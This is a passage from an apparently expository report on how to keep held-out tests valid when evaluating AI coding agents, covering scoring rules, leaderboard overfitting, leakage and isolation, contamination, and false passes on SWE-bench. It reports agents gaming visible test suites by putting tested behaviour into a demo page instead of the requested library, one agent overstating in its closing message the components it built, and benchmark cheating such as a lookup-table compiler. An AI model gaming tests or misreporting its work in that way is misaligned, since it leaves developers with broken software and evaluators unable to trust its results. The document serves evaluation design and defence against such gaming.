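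The 3/n bound does not apply to a designed suite. A program that passes 299 carefully chosen tests may fail more than 1% of the time in use if users do things the test author did not consider, or much less often if the tests concentrate on rare cases. Claude's C Compiler scored 83.3% but handles valid programs well, so the score does not mean that it mishandles one C program in six. A student who relies on the compiler to point out mistakes would be much worse off than someone compiling code that already works.

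A developer who is replacing an existing system can use two held-out suites, one of designed tests and one of real requests sampled at random from the old system's logs. The random sample can be used to estimate the new program's failure rate, with the old system's answers as expected results where people trust them. A new program that replaces nothing has no such logs, so its failure rate can't be estimated until people use it.

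### Does every test have to pass?

Researchers combine results from several tasks in two main ways, and *ReCUBE* (2026) reports both. Its strict pass rate is the share of tasks in which a program passes every test. Its average pass rate is the mean, over all the tasks, of the fraction of tests passed. If task i has T_i tests and the program passes P_i of them, the two scores over N tasks are

strict = (number of tasks with P_i = T_i) / N

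average = (P_1/T_1 + … + P_N/T_N) / N

Zero2Repo and GameEngineBench count a task as solved only if the program passes every test. ProgramBench does the same for its main score, because a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. Yang and colleagues warn in ProgramBench that the fraction of tests passed does not reliably track how much of a program works, and they recommend using it only to compare models. They also report a softer score, the share of tasks in which a program passes at least 95% of the tests.

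*IDE-Bench* (2026) makes the case for partial credit. On one of its tasks, three models passed 91.7% of the tests in each of five attempts but scored zero under the strict rule. The researchers think such near misses mostly come from output formatting and edge cases, and that the programs would still be useful to a developer. But they also mention requirements that appear only in the tests, and failing to meet one of those might not indicate a flaw in the program.

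In Zero2Repo, 23 of the 121 submissions that failed on the hidden tests passed at least 99% of them. One failed only 1 of 388 tests. Under the strict rule, these 23 submissions score zero, the same as the 51 runs that never received a complete result, most of which ran out of time or ended without a submission. Someone trying to improve the agent would want to separate the submissions that need a few corrections from the runs that need to finish.

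The strict rule also gets harder to satisfy as a suite grows. If a program passes each test independently with probability 99%, it has a 45% chance of passing all 80 tests in Zero2Repo's smallest suite and a 0.3% chance of passing all 585 in its largest. Actual results also depend on how difficult the task is. Of 18 configurations (combinations of a model and an agent program), 16 solved the task with 80 tests and 7 solved the one with 585, but none solved a navigation filter with 320. Even so, strict scores aren't comparable between suites of very different sizes. The strict rule also means that a single faulty test is enough to fail every correct program.

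Pass rates have their own problem when tasks have very different numbers of tests. The eight hard tasks in SWE-AGI produce three different winners under three rules:

| Scoring rule | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with every test passed | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Average of the eight pass rates | 87.9% | 91.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of all tests passed, pooled | 89.4% | 84.4% | 93.5% |

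Zhang and colleagues report the first two rows, and the third follows from their test counts. Claude Opus 4.6 does best in the pooled row because it passed all 8,221 tests of an HTML parser, which make up more than half of the total. It passed none of the 653 tests for a Python task, but that barely lowers its pooled score. These pass rates include the visible 10% of the tests, so they are probably a little higher than the rates on the hidden tests alone.

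A program that does nothing useful can also pick up points. In the SQL example with seven tests, a program that returns an error for every query passes the two tests that expect an error, for a pass rate of 29%. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) corrects for this by running the tests with no new code, which gives a floor, and with the original code, which gives a ceiling. The score is

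(tests passed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 7, a database that passes four tests scores 57% if there is no floor and 40% if the floor is 2. ProgramBench deals with the same problem by deleting any test that a dummy program passes. Without a check for weak tests, the dummy passed 18.5% of the generated tests on average.

The list of failed tests is more useful than any of these scores for deciding whether to accept a single program, because the scores count a missing comma in an error message and a wrong invoice total as one failure each.

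### What visible tests do for the agent

Hiding every test protects the measurement, but it can leave the agent with too little guidance. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework. In six runs, the agent had no access to the 222 tests, and its code passed between 148 and 189 of them. In twelve other runs, the agent could use the suite while working, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. Eleven of those runs finished with 221 or 222 passes. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the suite, and its code passed 161. But in seven of the eleven, at least some of the tested behaviour came from a demonstration page instead of the reusable library the task asked for.

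Simpler tasks show a similar rise. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a fairly small model, solved 24.3% of problems on the first attempt without the tests in its prompt and more than 50% with them. Showing only some of the tests gave a smaller improvement. The shown tests also counted towards the score, so the experiment can't distinguish better programs from programs fitted to those tests. The gains mostly remained when the researchers told the models not to use the tests.

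Feedback also can't help with a fault that no visible test triggers. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that 5.6% to 18.8% of programs that passed all the visible functional and security checks failed hidden ones, depending on the method. In one setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash revised none of its 55 programs because they had all passed the visible checks, but five of them failed the hidden checks. More rounds of revision would not have fixed those five, but a wider range of visible tests might have.

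Zhao and colleagues tried a wider range in SpecBench. They gave agents three versions of the visible suite and kept the held-out suite the same:

- The single-feature version had only the usual visible tests.
- The second version added composition tests.
- The full-coverage version added composition tests about as difficult as the held-out ones.

The results varied widely between tasks. Adding composition tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but on the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, no matter how many tests the agent could see.

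Zhao and colleagues explain the SQL result by saying that the agent could already build the shared parts of a database but had no reason to until a visible test required them. They suggest that on the compiler, the agent struggled with a larger set of tests that made conflicting demands on closely connected code. These demands presumably conflict only in the agent's design, since ordinary C compilers handle such combinations. Where the gap did not change, the combinations may have been too hard for the agent.

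These explanations are plausible, but the figures are less reliable than they look. With 11 held-out tests, a 26-point change in the SQL gap is about three tests in a single run. Gaps in AIDE runs on the compiler task ranged from 0 to 99 points, so part of the 25-point rise may be luck. The visible suite also changed between versions, so the gap could shrink because the agent did worse on harder visible tests, without any improvement on the held-out ones. The held-out score is a better comparison because that suite stayed the same.

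### Choosing which tests to show

Every test the agent sees can help it improve the program, but the held-out tests become less informative if they closely resemble the visible ones. Showing the agent a random half of one pool of tests doesn't avoid this, because neither half covers what the pool leaves out.

A developer with a reference implementation can easily produce more tests, so giving some to the agent doesn't have to leave fewer for measurement. It makes sense to decide first how many held-out tests the measurement needs, then give the agent as many others as will help it.

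*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* provides a good model for choosing which tests to hide. For each decision the finished agent has to make, it shows the builder a basic test and hides variations on it. If the agent handles refunds, a visible test might use an ordinary order, while a hidden one uses an order whose value is exactly at the refund threshold. Other hidden tests reword the request, or change the input in a specific way and check that the output changes to match. The builder therefore gets guidance on every kind of behaviour without seeing every test of it.

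When an agent extends existing software, the tests for features that already work are good candidates to show it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared agents extending code written by earlier agents with agents extending human-written code. In one version of the experiment, the repository included the tests for earlier requests, but the tests for the new request stayed hidden. The visible tests protected working features and revealed names and conventions that the new request relied on. They helped equally with both kinds of starting code, so they did not remove the disadvantage of building on an agent's work.

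It also helps to hold back some tests of a kind the agent has not seen, such as invalid inputs or a sample of real requests, as long as the specification covers them. If the program passes the hidden variations but fails this second group, the visible tests probably left out a whole area of the specification, and the developer can add tests of that area for the next version. In its production mode, *TDAD* moves the failed hidden tests themselves into the visible suite before rebuilding the agent. The rebuilt agent then needs new held-out tests to replace them.

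## What happens when held-out tests or their results reach the agent?

Once an agent learns how its program scored on a held-out suite and revises the program, the next score is weaker evidence than the first. How much weaker depends on how much each result reveals and how many results the agent gets. A leaked test or answer can weaken the evidence just as much in one step.

### Results without the tests

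The Microsoft experiment by Ma and colleagues shows how much test results alone can affect an agent's work. The agent, GitHub Copilot CLI running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, had to rebuild a data table as a reusable library. The 222 hidden tests open a web page and click, type and drag as a user would.

Of the twelve runs with access to the suite, six had instructions that described it as "a development aid, not as the goal". The instructions for the other six left out that warning and told the agent to run the suite, fix the failures and run it again.

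| Access to the suite | Model | Tests passed in each run | Runs where the page bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Results, with the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Results, with the warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Results, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
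| Results, without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

The libraries from the runs without the suite were real but incomplete. The score of 161 comes from the run in which GPT-5.5 had access to the suite but never used it.

The last column shows what the scores missed. The tests can only reach the library through a web page that uses it, and in these runs the agent wrote that page too. The tests pass whether the page calls the library's sorting code or contains its own. Ma and colleagues traced where four features came from: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the grid with the keyboard. In seven runs, the page had its own version of at least one of these features, with 20 cases in all. In 12 cases the page ignored the library's code for the feature, and in the other 8 the library had no working version.

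To confirm that the page ignored the library, the researchers replaced the library's code for a feature with code that does nothing and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a Claude run whose page did use the library, the same change cut the passes from 29 to 17. Disabling any of the 12 ignored features did not change the score, while disabling three features that a page did use caused failures every time.

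A developer who installed one of these libraries in another application would find features missing or would be relying on code that no test had run. In one run, GPT-5.5 delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library. The file passed 221 tests, and the agent's closing message listed the components it had supposedly built.

The task statement asked for reusable building blocks and ruled out monolithic demos, so the seven runs are false passes. The suite missed them because no test used the library from a page that the agent had not written. A few such tests, kept out of the agent's feedback loop, would have caught all seven.

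The researchers did write pages of that kind for the six runs without the suite, because those runs left no page for the tests to use. This weakens the comparison a little, because an agent that delivers no page can't hide features in one, so the zeros for those runs partly follow from the study's design. But the libraries from those runs did contain their own code for selecting, sorting and resizing, which some of the later libraries did not.

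Access to the suite also made the agents work longer. Claude spent 17 to 27 minutes per run without it and 65 to 221 minutes with it, running the suite 35 to 114 times. Some of the higher scores probably came from the extra work rather than from the test results.

The agent also saw each test's name alongside its pass or fail result. One name includes the expected value, a required cell height of 34 pixels, although Ma and colleagues argue that a test's name reveals nothing about how the test checks the behaviour.

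The study covers one task and two models, with three runs in each cell of the table, so it is too small to show how common the problem is. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in all five runs in which it used the suite. Claude bypassed it only in the version without the warning, but that version also changed several other instructions, so the warning may not explain the difference.

### How repeated scores mislead

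Machine-learning competitions have the same problem in a simpler form. Entrants submit lists of predicted answers, a public leaderboard scores each list against a hidden answer key, and entrants use the scores to improve their next list. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) works out how inaccurate such scores can become.

Suppose someone writes k programs before seeing any results, then runs them all on n hidden tests drawn at random. The chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

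2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin that holds for all k scores at once:

ε = √( ln(40k) / 2n )

With 300 tests, the margin of error is 8 points for one program, 12 points for 100 and 15 points for 10,000. For k programs and n tests, the margin grows very slowly with k, as the square root of (log k)/n, so one suite can be used to test a great many programs if nobody changes a program in response to the scores.

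The formula no longer holds once later submissions depend on earlier scores. For example, suppose an entrant who knows nothing about the answers to 100 yes/no tests submits 20 lists of random guesses. Each list gets about 50 right, typically give or take about 4. A list that scores 54 agrees with the answer key slightly more often than not, and so does a list that scores 46 if the entrant reverses all its answers.

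After reversing the low-scoring lists, the entrant has 20 lists that are each right about 54% of the time. The entrant then takes the most common answer for each test. The combined list scores 64% on average, but it would score 50% on new tests because the entrant still knows nothing about the correct answers. Blum and Hardt use a simpler rule that discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which gives about 60% here.

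| Lists submitted | Best single list | Combined list | Combined list on new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59% | 64% | 50% |
| 100 | 62% | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 99% | 50% |

Picking the best of many random lists helps only a little, because very lucky lists are rare. Combining them works much better, because every score gives some information about the answer key. As long as the advantage is small, it is roughly √(k/n)/π, so it grows with the square root of k instead of the square root of log k. An entrant who changed one answer at a time and watched the score would do even better, learning the whole key after about 100 submissions.

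Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. Under the scoring rule that the competition site Kaggle used, the public score rose far above the true score as submissions accumulated, while the same list of guesses scored about 50% on the other 8,000 answers.

Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. Once one random list has scored well by luck, most later ones score lower, and the entrant learns almost nothing from them. Under the Ladder, the error stays within about the cube root of (log k)/n, whatever strategy the entrant uses. No scoring rule can guarantee an error smaller than the square root of (log k)/n, which is the rate for programs written in advance.

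The Ladder draws on a paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues about an analyst who asks many questions of one dataset and chooses each question based on the earlier answers. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² such questions about a dataset of n examples. Blum and Hardt's Ladder avoids this limit by tracking only the best score so far instead of trying to give an accurate score for every submission.

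Splitting submissions between accounts weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden answers needed to keep the error within ε grows in proportion to M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts an entrant holds. Ten coding agents that submit separately and share their scores are much like one entrant with ten accounts, so the test suite would need about ten times as many tests for the same accuracy.

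Real entrants may come nowhere near these worst cases. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. They found little overfitting to the public scores, and the Ladder would have ranked the leading entries almost identically. Their explanation is that people who use a score only to check whether their latest version is clearly better already follow something like the Ladder's rule.

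A coding agent that sees which tests fail will often work through them one by one. Results for each test also reveal much more than a total score. If the tests have yes/no answers, the per-test results from a single submission reveal every answer. Most software tests have many possible wrong outputs, so a failure reveals less, unless the test's name or error message includes the correct output.

### Resubmitting until the tests pass

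In SWE-AGI, an agent that fails the private tests can revise its program and submit again. Zhang and colleagues score only the final submission, but the earlier verdicts have already influenced it. The agent can therefore optimise its program against the private tests, as the students in the C course could with the secret suite.

The damage depends on what the verdict contains. If an agent is told only "passed" or "failed" and stops at the first "passed", then every agent that reaches its tenth submission has received the same nine "failed" verdicts. It could have written all ten programs in advance, so the slow growth with log k applies rather than the fast growth with k.

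This makes it possible to work out how many extra tests the loop needs. As before, a program with a fault that affects a share q of all possible tests passes n random tests with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that any of N such submissions passes is at most N(1 − q)^n. For a fault that affects 1% of tests, keeping that chance below 5% takes:

- 299 tests for one submission
- 528 tests for ten submissions
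- 757 tests for a hundred submissions

Most of SWE-AGI's suites are large enough to remain useful when an agent submits repeatedly. The smallest has about 88 private tests, which have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 3.3% of tests if the agent submits once. With ten submissions, the fault has to affect 5.8% of tests for the same chance of being caught. These numbers no longer apply if the evaluator also reports how many tests failed, or which ones, because the agent can use that information to guide its revisions.

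Success rates are also hard to compare between benchmarks that let the agent resubmit after a verdict and those that don't. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of SWE-AGI's 22 tasks with the option to resubmit. Zero2Repo gives the agent no verdict, and under that rule GPT-5.3-Codex might have failed some of those 19 tasks.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, an Amazon study of agents that extend their own earlier code, provides some evidence about the effect of telling an agent only that it failed. Each agent receives a chain of 20 requests on one codebase, and the chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. Without feedback, ten models completed 51% of chains on average. This rose to 59% when the researchers told the agent after each failed request that verification had failed and allowed one repair.

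The tests that triggered the message were also used to evaluate the repair, so the increase could in principle be an artefact. The next request in the chain has its own tests, which provide a partly independent check. Agents failed the next request no more often on repaired code than on code that had passed from the start, but failed much more often on unrepaired code. This suggests that the agents mostly fixed real faults. With the repairs, however, the share of chains in which some working feature broke along the way rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

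When told only that their code had failed, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failures after one rejection and 54% to 59% after eight, with little gain after the fourth. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three of these bare rejections. The feedback that helps the agent most also does the most to make the held-out suite visible to it.

### Hidden tests as a training reward

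In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program rewards the successful ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the reward often comes from tests. Yang and colleagues suggest using Zero2Repo's tasks this way, with the reward coming from the hidden test suite.

Such training never shows the model the tests, but it uses their results to change the model, so a later score on the same tasks is no longer a held-out score. The argument about receiving only "failed" doesn't help here, because training continues after the successes and depends on which attempts succeeded.

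Training also reinforces wrong programs that pass the suite, because they earn the same reward as correct ones. If a model can pass by putting the tested behaviour in a demo page, as GPT-5.5 did in the Microsoft experiment, training rewards that as much as building the library. Ma and colleagues say that training on test results may have produced the behaviour they saw, but their experiment can't show whether it did.

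A new suite for a new program can still be held out, even from a model that has trained on thousands of other suites. If a developer writes tests for an in-house billing system, the model may have picked up bad habits from its training, but it has not been fitted to those particular tests. A public benchmark is harder to judge because outsiders usually can't find out whether a company used the benchmark's tests as a reward in training.

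### When visible tests leave the main result intact

Leaked tests can raise scores without changing a study's conclusion. *BOBA* compared agent-written and human-written starting code twice, each time using code that had passed its tests. In the first run, the grader added the hidden tests inside the agent's container and saved the result, so the tests for earlier requests were visible in the repository.

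In the second version, the grader copied the agent's code elsewhere and tested the copy, so no hidden test reached the agent. Two models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, had clean runs in both versions, with everything else kept the same. The visible tests raised their success rates by 4 to 5 points on both kinds of starting code. The difference between agent-written and human-written code changed by −0.4 to +1.5 points, and each change could have been due to chance.

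The leak therefore affected the measured success rates of the agents, but hardly affected the comparison that *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* set out to make. That depended on the leak helping both sides equally, which the researchers could confirm only by repeating the experiment without it. A comparison between two agents would have been less reliable, because one agent might look for old tests and learn from them while the other ignores them.

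### How tests and answers leak

Most leaks happen because the people who set up a task leave held-out material where the agent can reach it. An agent that explores its working directory or searches for documentation may come across an answer without looking for one.

| Route | What can reach the agent | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Repository history | later versions that include the fix or its tests | remove later history before the agent starts |
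| Web access | the original project, published solutions or the tests themselves | restrict the network |
| Files in the environment | tests, grading logs or an installed copy of the original program | add the tests after submission, in a separate container |
| Training data | code, tests or answers that the model saw before the task began | private or newly written tests |
| Earlier verdicts | which behaviour still fails | a final suite that runs once |

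The effect of a leak depends on what the agent finds. If it finds the original program's source code and copies it, the delivered program may well be correct and rightly pass a held-out suite. The result doesn't measure the agent's ability, though, and the copying may breach a licence. If the agent finds the tests or their expected results, it can pass without a working program, like the lookup-table compiler from SpecBench. Leaked tests are therefore the main concern for a developer deciding whether to use a program, while both kinds of leak matter to someone comparing agents.

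Instructions alone are a weak barrier to cheating. Ma and colleagues cite ProgramBench, which flagged 20% to 36% of the stronger models' runs for cheating. This is a reason to block agents' access to forbidden material as well as tell them not to use it.

### Judging in a separate container

The most dependable way to keep hidden tests from the agent is to add them only after it has finished. Zero2Repo, for example, copies the submitted workspace into a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own files and installed software) with no network connection, and adds the hidden tests only there.

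The fresh container also protects the grading. While working, an agent can install packages, set environment variables or alter the tools that run the tests, sometimes for good reasons. Zero2Repo copies only the workspace into the fresh container, so these changes can't affect the verdict. In *GameEngineBench*, where agents write code for multiplayer games, the grader also replaces any test directory the agent left in the project.

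Using separate containers for the agent and the judge can itself cause failures. If a program relies on a package that the agent installed outside the workspace, it will work in the agent's container and fail in the judge's. The instructions have to specify what the judge will copy. Otherwise, the failure results from a rule the agent was never given.

Network restrictions need more thought because developers normally let agents look things up. Zero2Repo blocks code-hosting sites, stops the package manager from installing the original project, and scans each submission for attempts to import it. If the scan finds one, the agent gets a single chance to correct it, without feedback from the hidden tests. SWE-AGI allows web search but has agents write in MoonBit, a language with so little published code that a search is unlikely to turn up a program to copy.

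Evaluators can check the agent's logs afterwards to see whether the isolation worked. *GameEngineBench* reports a scan of the recorded actions from 1,202 of 1,210 runs, which found no access to the tests or solutions. The other eight runs hit the time limit and left no record. Such a scan takes little effort and is worth doing, but it only finds the kinds of access it looks for, and it can't detect anything the model remembered from training.

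### What the model already remembers

A model may have learned a project's code in training, and running the agent in a container can't remove that knowledge. Benchmark builders call this contamination, and it is likely when tasks come from popular open-source projects. Zero2Repo replaces project names, author names and web addresses with neutral ones so that the task doesn't identify its source. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still recognise the project from its behaviour and recall the code.

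*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* measured how much code models remembered. Its 140 projects are public, and nearly all the changes in the benchmark date from before the models' training ended. Three Claude models, including the one with the highest score, reproduced 14% to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word. They remembered code from the benchmark no better than other code from the same projects, and they did not do measurably better on the projects they had memorised.

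That result is reassuring but imprecise. The margins of error were 12 to 18 points either way, so memory could have added ten points on those projects without the study detecting it. The result also concerns memory of the projects' code, not of the hidden tests. A model that had memorised the tests would be a worse problem for anyone relying on the verdict.

Keeping tests private keeps them out of training data, but outsiders then can't check them for mistakes. *BOBA* published its hidden tests, the correct solutions and the full record of every run. This lets anyone verify the results, but it also lets any company train on the answers, deliberately or by collecting web pages in bulk. The published scores are unaffected because the tested models predate the release. Scores for later models will be harder to trust, and the benchmark will need new tests.

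Replacing held-out tests is fairly easy with a reference implementation, since it supplies the expected results for new inputs. New inputs expose code that relies on memorised answers or a lookup table. But if they come from the same generator as the old ones, they won't reveal the kinds of fault that the old tests missed, so it is worth writing some of the new tests directly from the specification.

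A developer with a private project has less to do if the specification and tests are unpublished, because no model has trained on them. The tests can still leak, for example if they sit in a repository that the agent can search, or if an earlier failure report is still in a shared folder.

### Using the final suite once

Kaggle protects its final rankings by splitting the hidden answers in two. One part produces the public scores during the competition. The other produces the final ranking after the competition ends, when entrants can no longer adjust their submissions in response. Blum and Hardt point out that this doesn't make the public scores more accurate, but that the final ranking stays sound even if entrants have thoroughly overfitted to the public part.

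The same arrangement suits software. A developer can show the agent one suite in full, use a second for occasional checks during the work, and save a third for the finished program. The second suite becomes a less reliable measure each time the agent gets a result, though more slowly if the result is only "passed" or "failed". Only the third provides a clean measurement, and the developer shouldn't look at its results early, because they may pass on hints. If a date test fails and the developer tells the agent to "double-check the leap years", that test is no longer held out.

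If a program fails the final suite, it makes sense to repair it rather than throw it away. If the agent is told only that the program failed, the developer can run the same suite on the repaired version with little loss of assurance. By the formula above, two submissions need 368 tests to give the same assurance as 299 tests with one submission. If the developer shows the agent the failed tests, or describes them in enough detail to help with the repair, they become visible tests, and the repaired version needs new held-out tests of the same requirements.

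## How often does a held-out suite give the wrong verdict?

Even if no agent has seen a held-out suite, it can pass a program that violates the specification (a false pass) or fail one that meets it (a false fail). Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real Python bugs, because so many agents have submitted patches to be checked with its hidden tests. Estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from about 5% to 20%. False fails are harder to count, but OpenAI found tests that reject correct programs in at least 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

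### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench

Finding false passes requires a second check of patches that have already passed. Three studies of SWE-bench did this by comparing agents' patches with the developers' own fixes. They generated new tests, ran them on both versions of the program and looked for differences.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the new tests for two versions of SWE-bench, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks). They ran these tests on patches from the public leaderboards that had passed the original tests. When a patch and the developers' fix gave different results, two of the researchers read both and decided whether the original tests were too weak.

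In one task, the plotting library seaborn must fit a curve through a set of points even if some values are missing. The original test has values missing from both the x and the y coordinates. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that drops missing values from the x and y lists separately and raises an error if the lists then have different lengths. The patch passed the original test, but it fails when only an x value is missing.

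The researchers found weak tests in 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks. On those 23 Lite tasks, 599 patches had passed the original tests, and 170 of them (28%) were wrong. On the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of 584 (16%) were wrong. Both percentages cover only tasks with weak tests, so they overstate the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 44 agents re-scored on Lite had about 3,450 passing patches in total, and the 170 wrong ones are about 5% of these. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses any fault that GPT-4o's tests don't expose.

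In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. The researchers first ran all of each project's existing test files, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and Django's existing decoder for that format could not read the result.

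The researchers then had a language model write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily a fault, so they inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When automatic evaluation was off, SymPy rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check in that mode, so SymPy would also accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

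In one undecided case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a certain kind of figure, because of the figure's link to the canvas that displays it. The agent's patch removes the link before saving and leaves it empty after loading, while the developers' fix keeps the canvas available. The only request in the bug report is for the crash to stop, so the report doesn't settle which behaviour is right.

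If the 77 patches are typical and all the undecided ones count as correct, about 11% of the 877 passing patches were wrong, including those that only the projects' own tests caught, and the agents' scores were about six percentage points too high. If the undecided patches all count as wrong, the share of wrong patches rises to about 31%. Better tests can't narrow this range, because the bug reports don't specify what the tests should require.

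The highest of the three estimates comes from SWE-ABS, a later project with the same lead author as UTBoost. Yu and colleagues ran their strengthened tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025 and rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches.

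| Study | Passing patches considered | Judged wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, 23 Lite tasks with weak tests | 599 | 170 | 28% |
| UTBoost, 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | 584 | 92 | 16% |
| Wang and colleagues, all the projects' own tests | 877 | 68 | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues, estimate from 77 inspected patches | 877 | about 97 | 11% |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 2,184 | 20% |

SWE-ABS's figure may be higher than the 11% partly because its tests have to pass or fail every patch, including those a human reader would call undecidable. The researchers also had to correct over-strict tests for 53 tasks. If the new tests for those tasks are left out, the total falls to 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%.

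These percentages are shares of passing patches. The share of wrong patches that pass can be much higher. The top agent in SWE-ABS originally passed 394 of the 500 tasks, and the new tests rejected 83 of those patches, or 21%. If the other 106 tasks were genuine failures, the agent got 189 tasks wrong, and the original tests missed 83 of them, or 44%.

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and the best agent at the time solved only 46% of it. On 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the strengthened tests cut agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. The comparison is rough because the researchers sampled only tasks that at least one agent had passed.

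### Security patches that only stop the crash

Benchmarks of security fixes often pass a patch if it stops the program from crashing on one input that crashed the unpatched version. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how often this is misleading. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they had the crashing input, the project's existing tests and the tests the maintainers added with the real fix.

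| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the existing tests | Passes the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' new tests. The task would look nearly solved if stopping the crash were the only check. Almost every patch passes the existing tests, so running them adds little.

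A bug in PHP shows how a patch can stop a crash without being correct. PHP's `range()` function, which makes a list of evenly spaced values, crashed on `range(9.9, [])`, whose second argument is an empty list. The maintainers corrected the condition that had mistaken these arguments for strings. Another possible patch adds a check at the point of the crash and raises an error unless both arguments are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests. But the second patch rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept because it allows a mixture of numbers and numeric strings. The maintainers' new test includes this call.

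The crash test also becomes less informative once the agent can see it. On the 62 Go bugs, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, with and without a short program that triggers the fault. Without the program, the model stopped the crash in 43 cases and passed the maintainers' tests in 26. With it, the model stopped the crash in 59 cases and passed those tests in 30. The share of crash-stopping patches that failed the maintainers' tests therefore rose from about 40% to 49%. Each condition ran only once, so small differences could be chance.

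The maintainers' tests can be wrong too. Some of Opus 4.7's 33 rejected patches may be acceptable fixes that differ from what the maintainers had in mind, and some of the 68 that passed may have faults that nobody tested for. Le and colleagues chose bugs with clear reproductions and good tests, so the percentages may not hold for less well-maintained projects. But whatever the exact figures, a suite made of one crashing input and the project's old tests will pass many patches that the maintainers would reject.

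### A compiler that passed a suite of over 900 programs

Even a large, widely used suite can give a false pass. Claude's C Compiler passes the whole GCC torture suite but accepts invalid programs, so a customer who used that suite for acceptance would have approved a faulty compiler. For example, the compiler lets a program initialize a floating-point variable to `"hello"` or repeat a `case` label in a `switch` statement.

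Its score of 83.3% on SpecBench's held-out tests is made up of very different results on three kinds of test:

| Held-out tests | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from the GCC torture suite | 150 | 150 |
| Valid programs that combine features | 88 | 86 to 88 |
| Invalid programs that the compiler must reject | 61 | 11 to 13 |
| All | 299 | 249 |

The first row relies on Zhao and colleagues' report that the compiler passes every torture test. The other two rows follow from the compiler's total score and its pass rate of more than 97% on the combined-feature tests.

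SpecBench hid the 150 torture tests from the agents in its own experiments, but this compiler's development had relied on them. Only the other 149 tests were held out for this compiler, and it passed 99 of them, or 66%. A benchmark's held-out score can be too high for a program developed outside the benchmark's own experiments, because its development may have relied on some of the hidden tests.

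Tests of invalid programs can easily be stricter than the specification. The C standard requires a compiler to report errors such as a duplicate `case` label, but it doesn't require the compiler to stop. A compiler that printed a warning and carried on could meet the standard and still fail a test that requires it to reject the program. Claude's C Compiler accepted the invalid programs without any warning, so the strictness of the tests doesn't explain its failures.

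### Correct programs that fail

SWE-bench Verified was an early attempt to remove false fails. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers review SWE-bench tasks, looking for vague bug reports and for tests that were too specific or had little to do with the bug. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that the reviewers considered sound.

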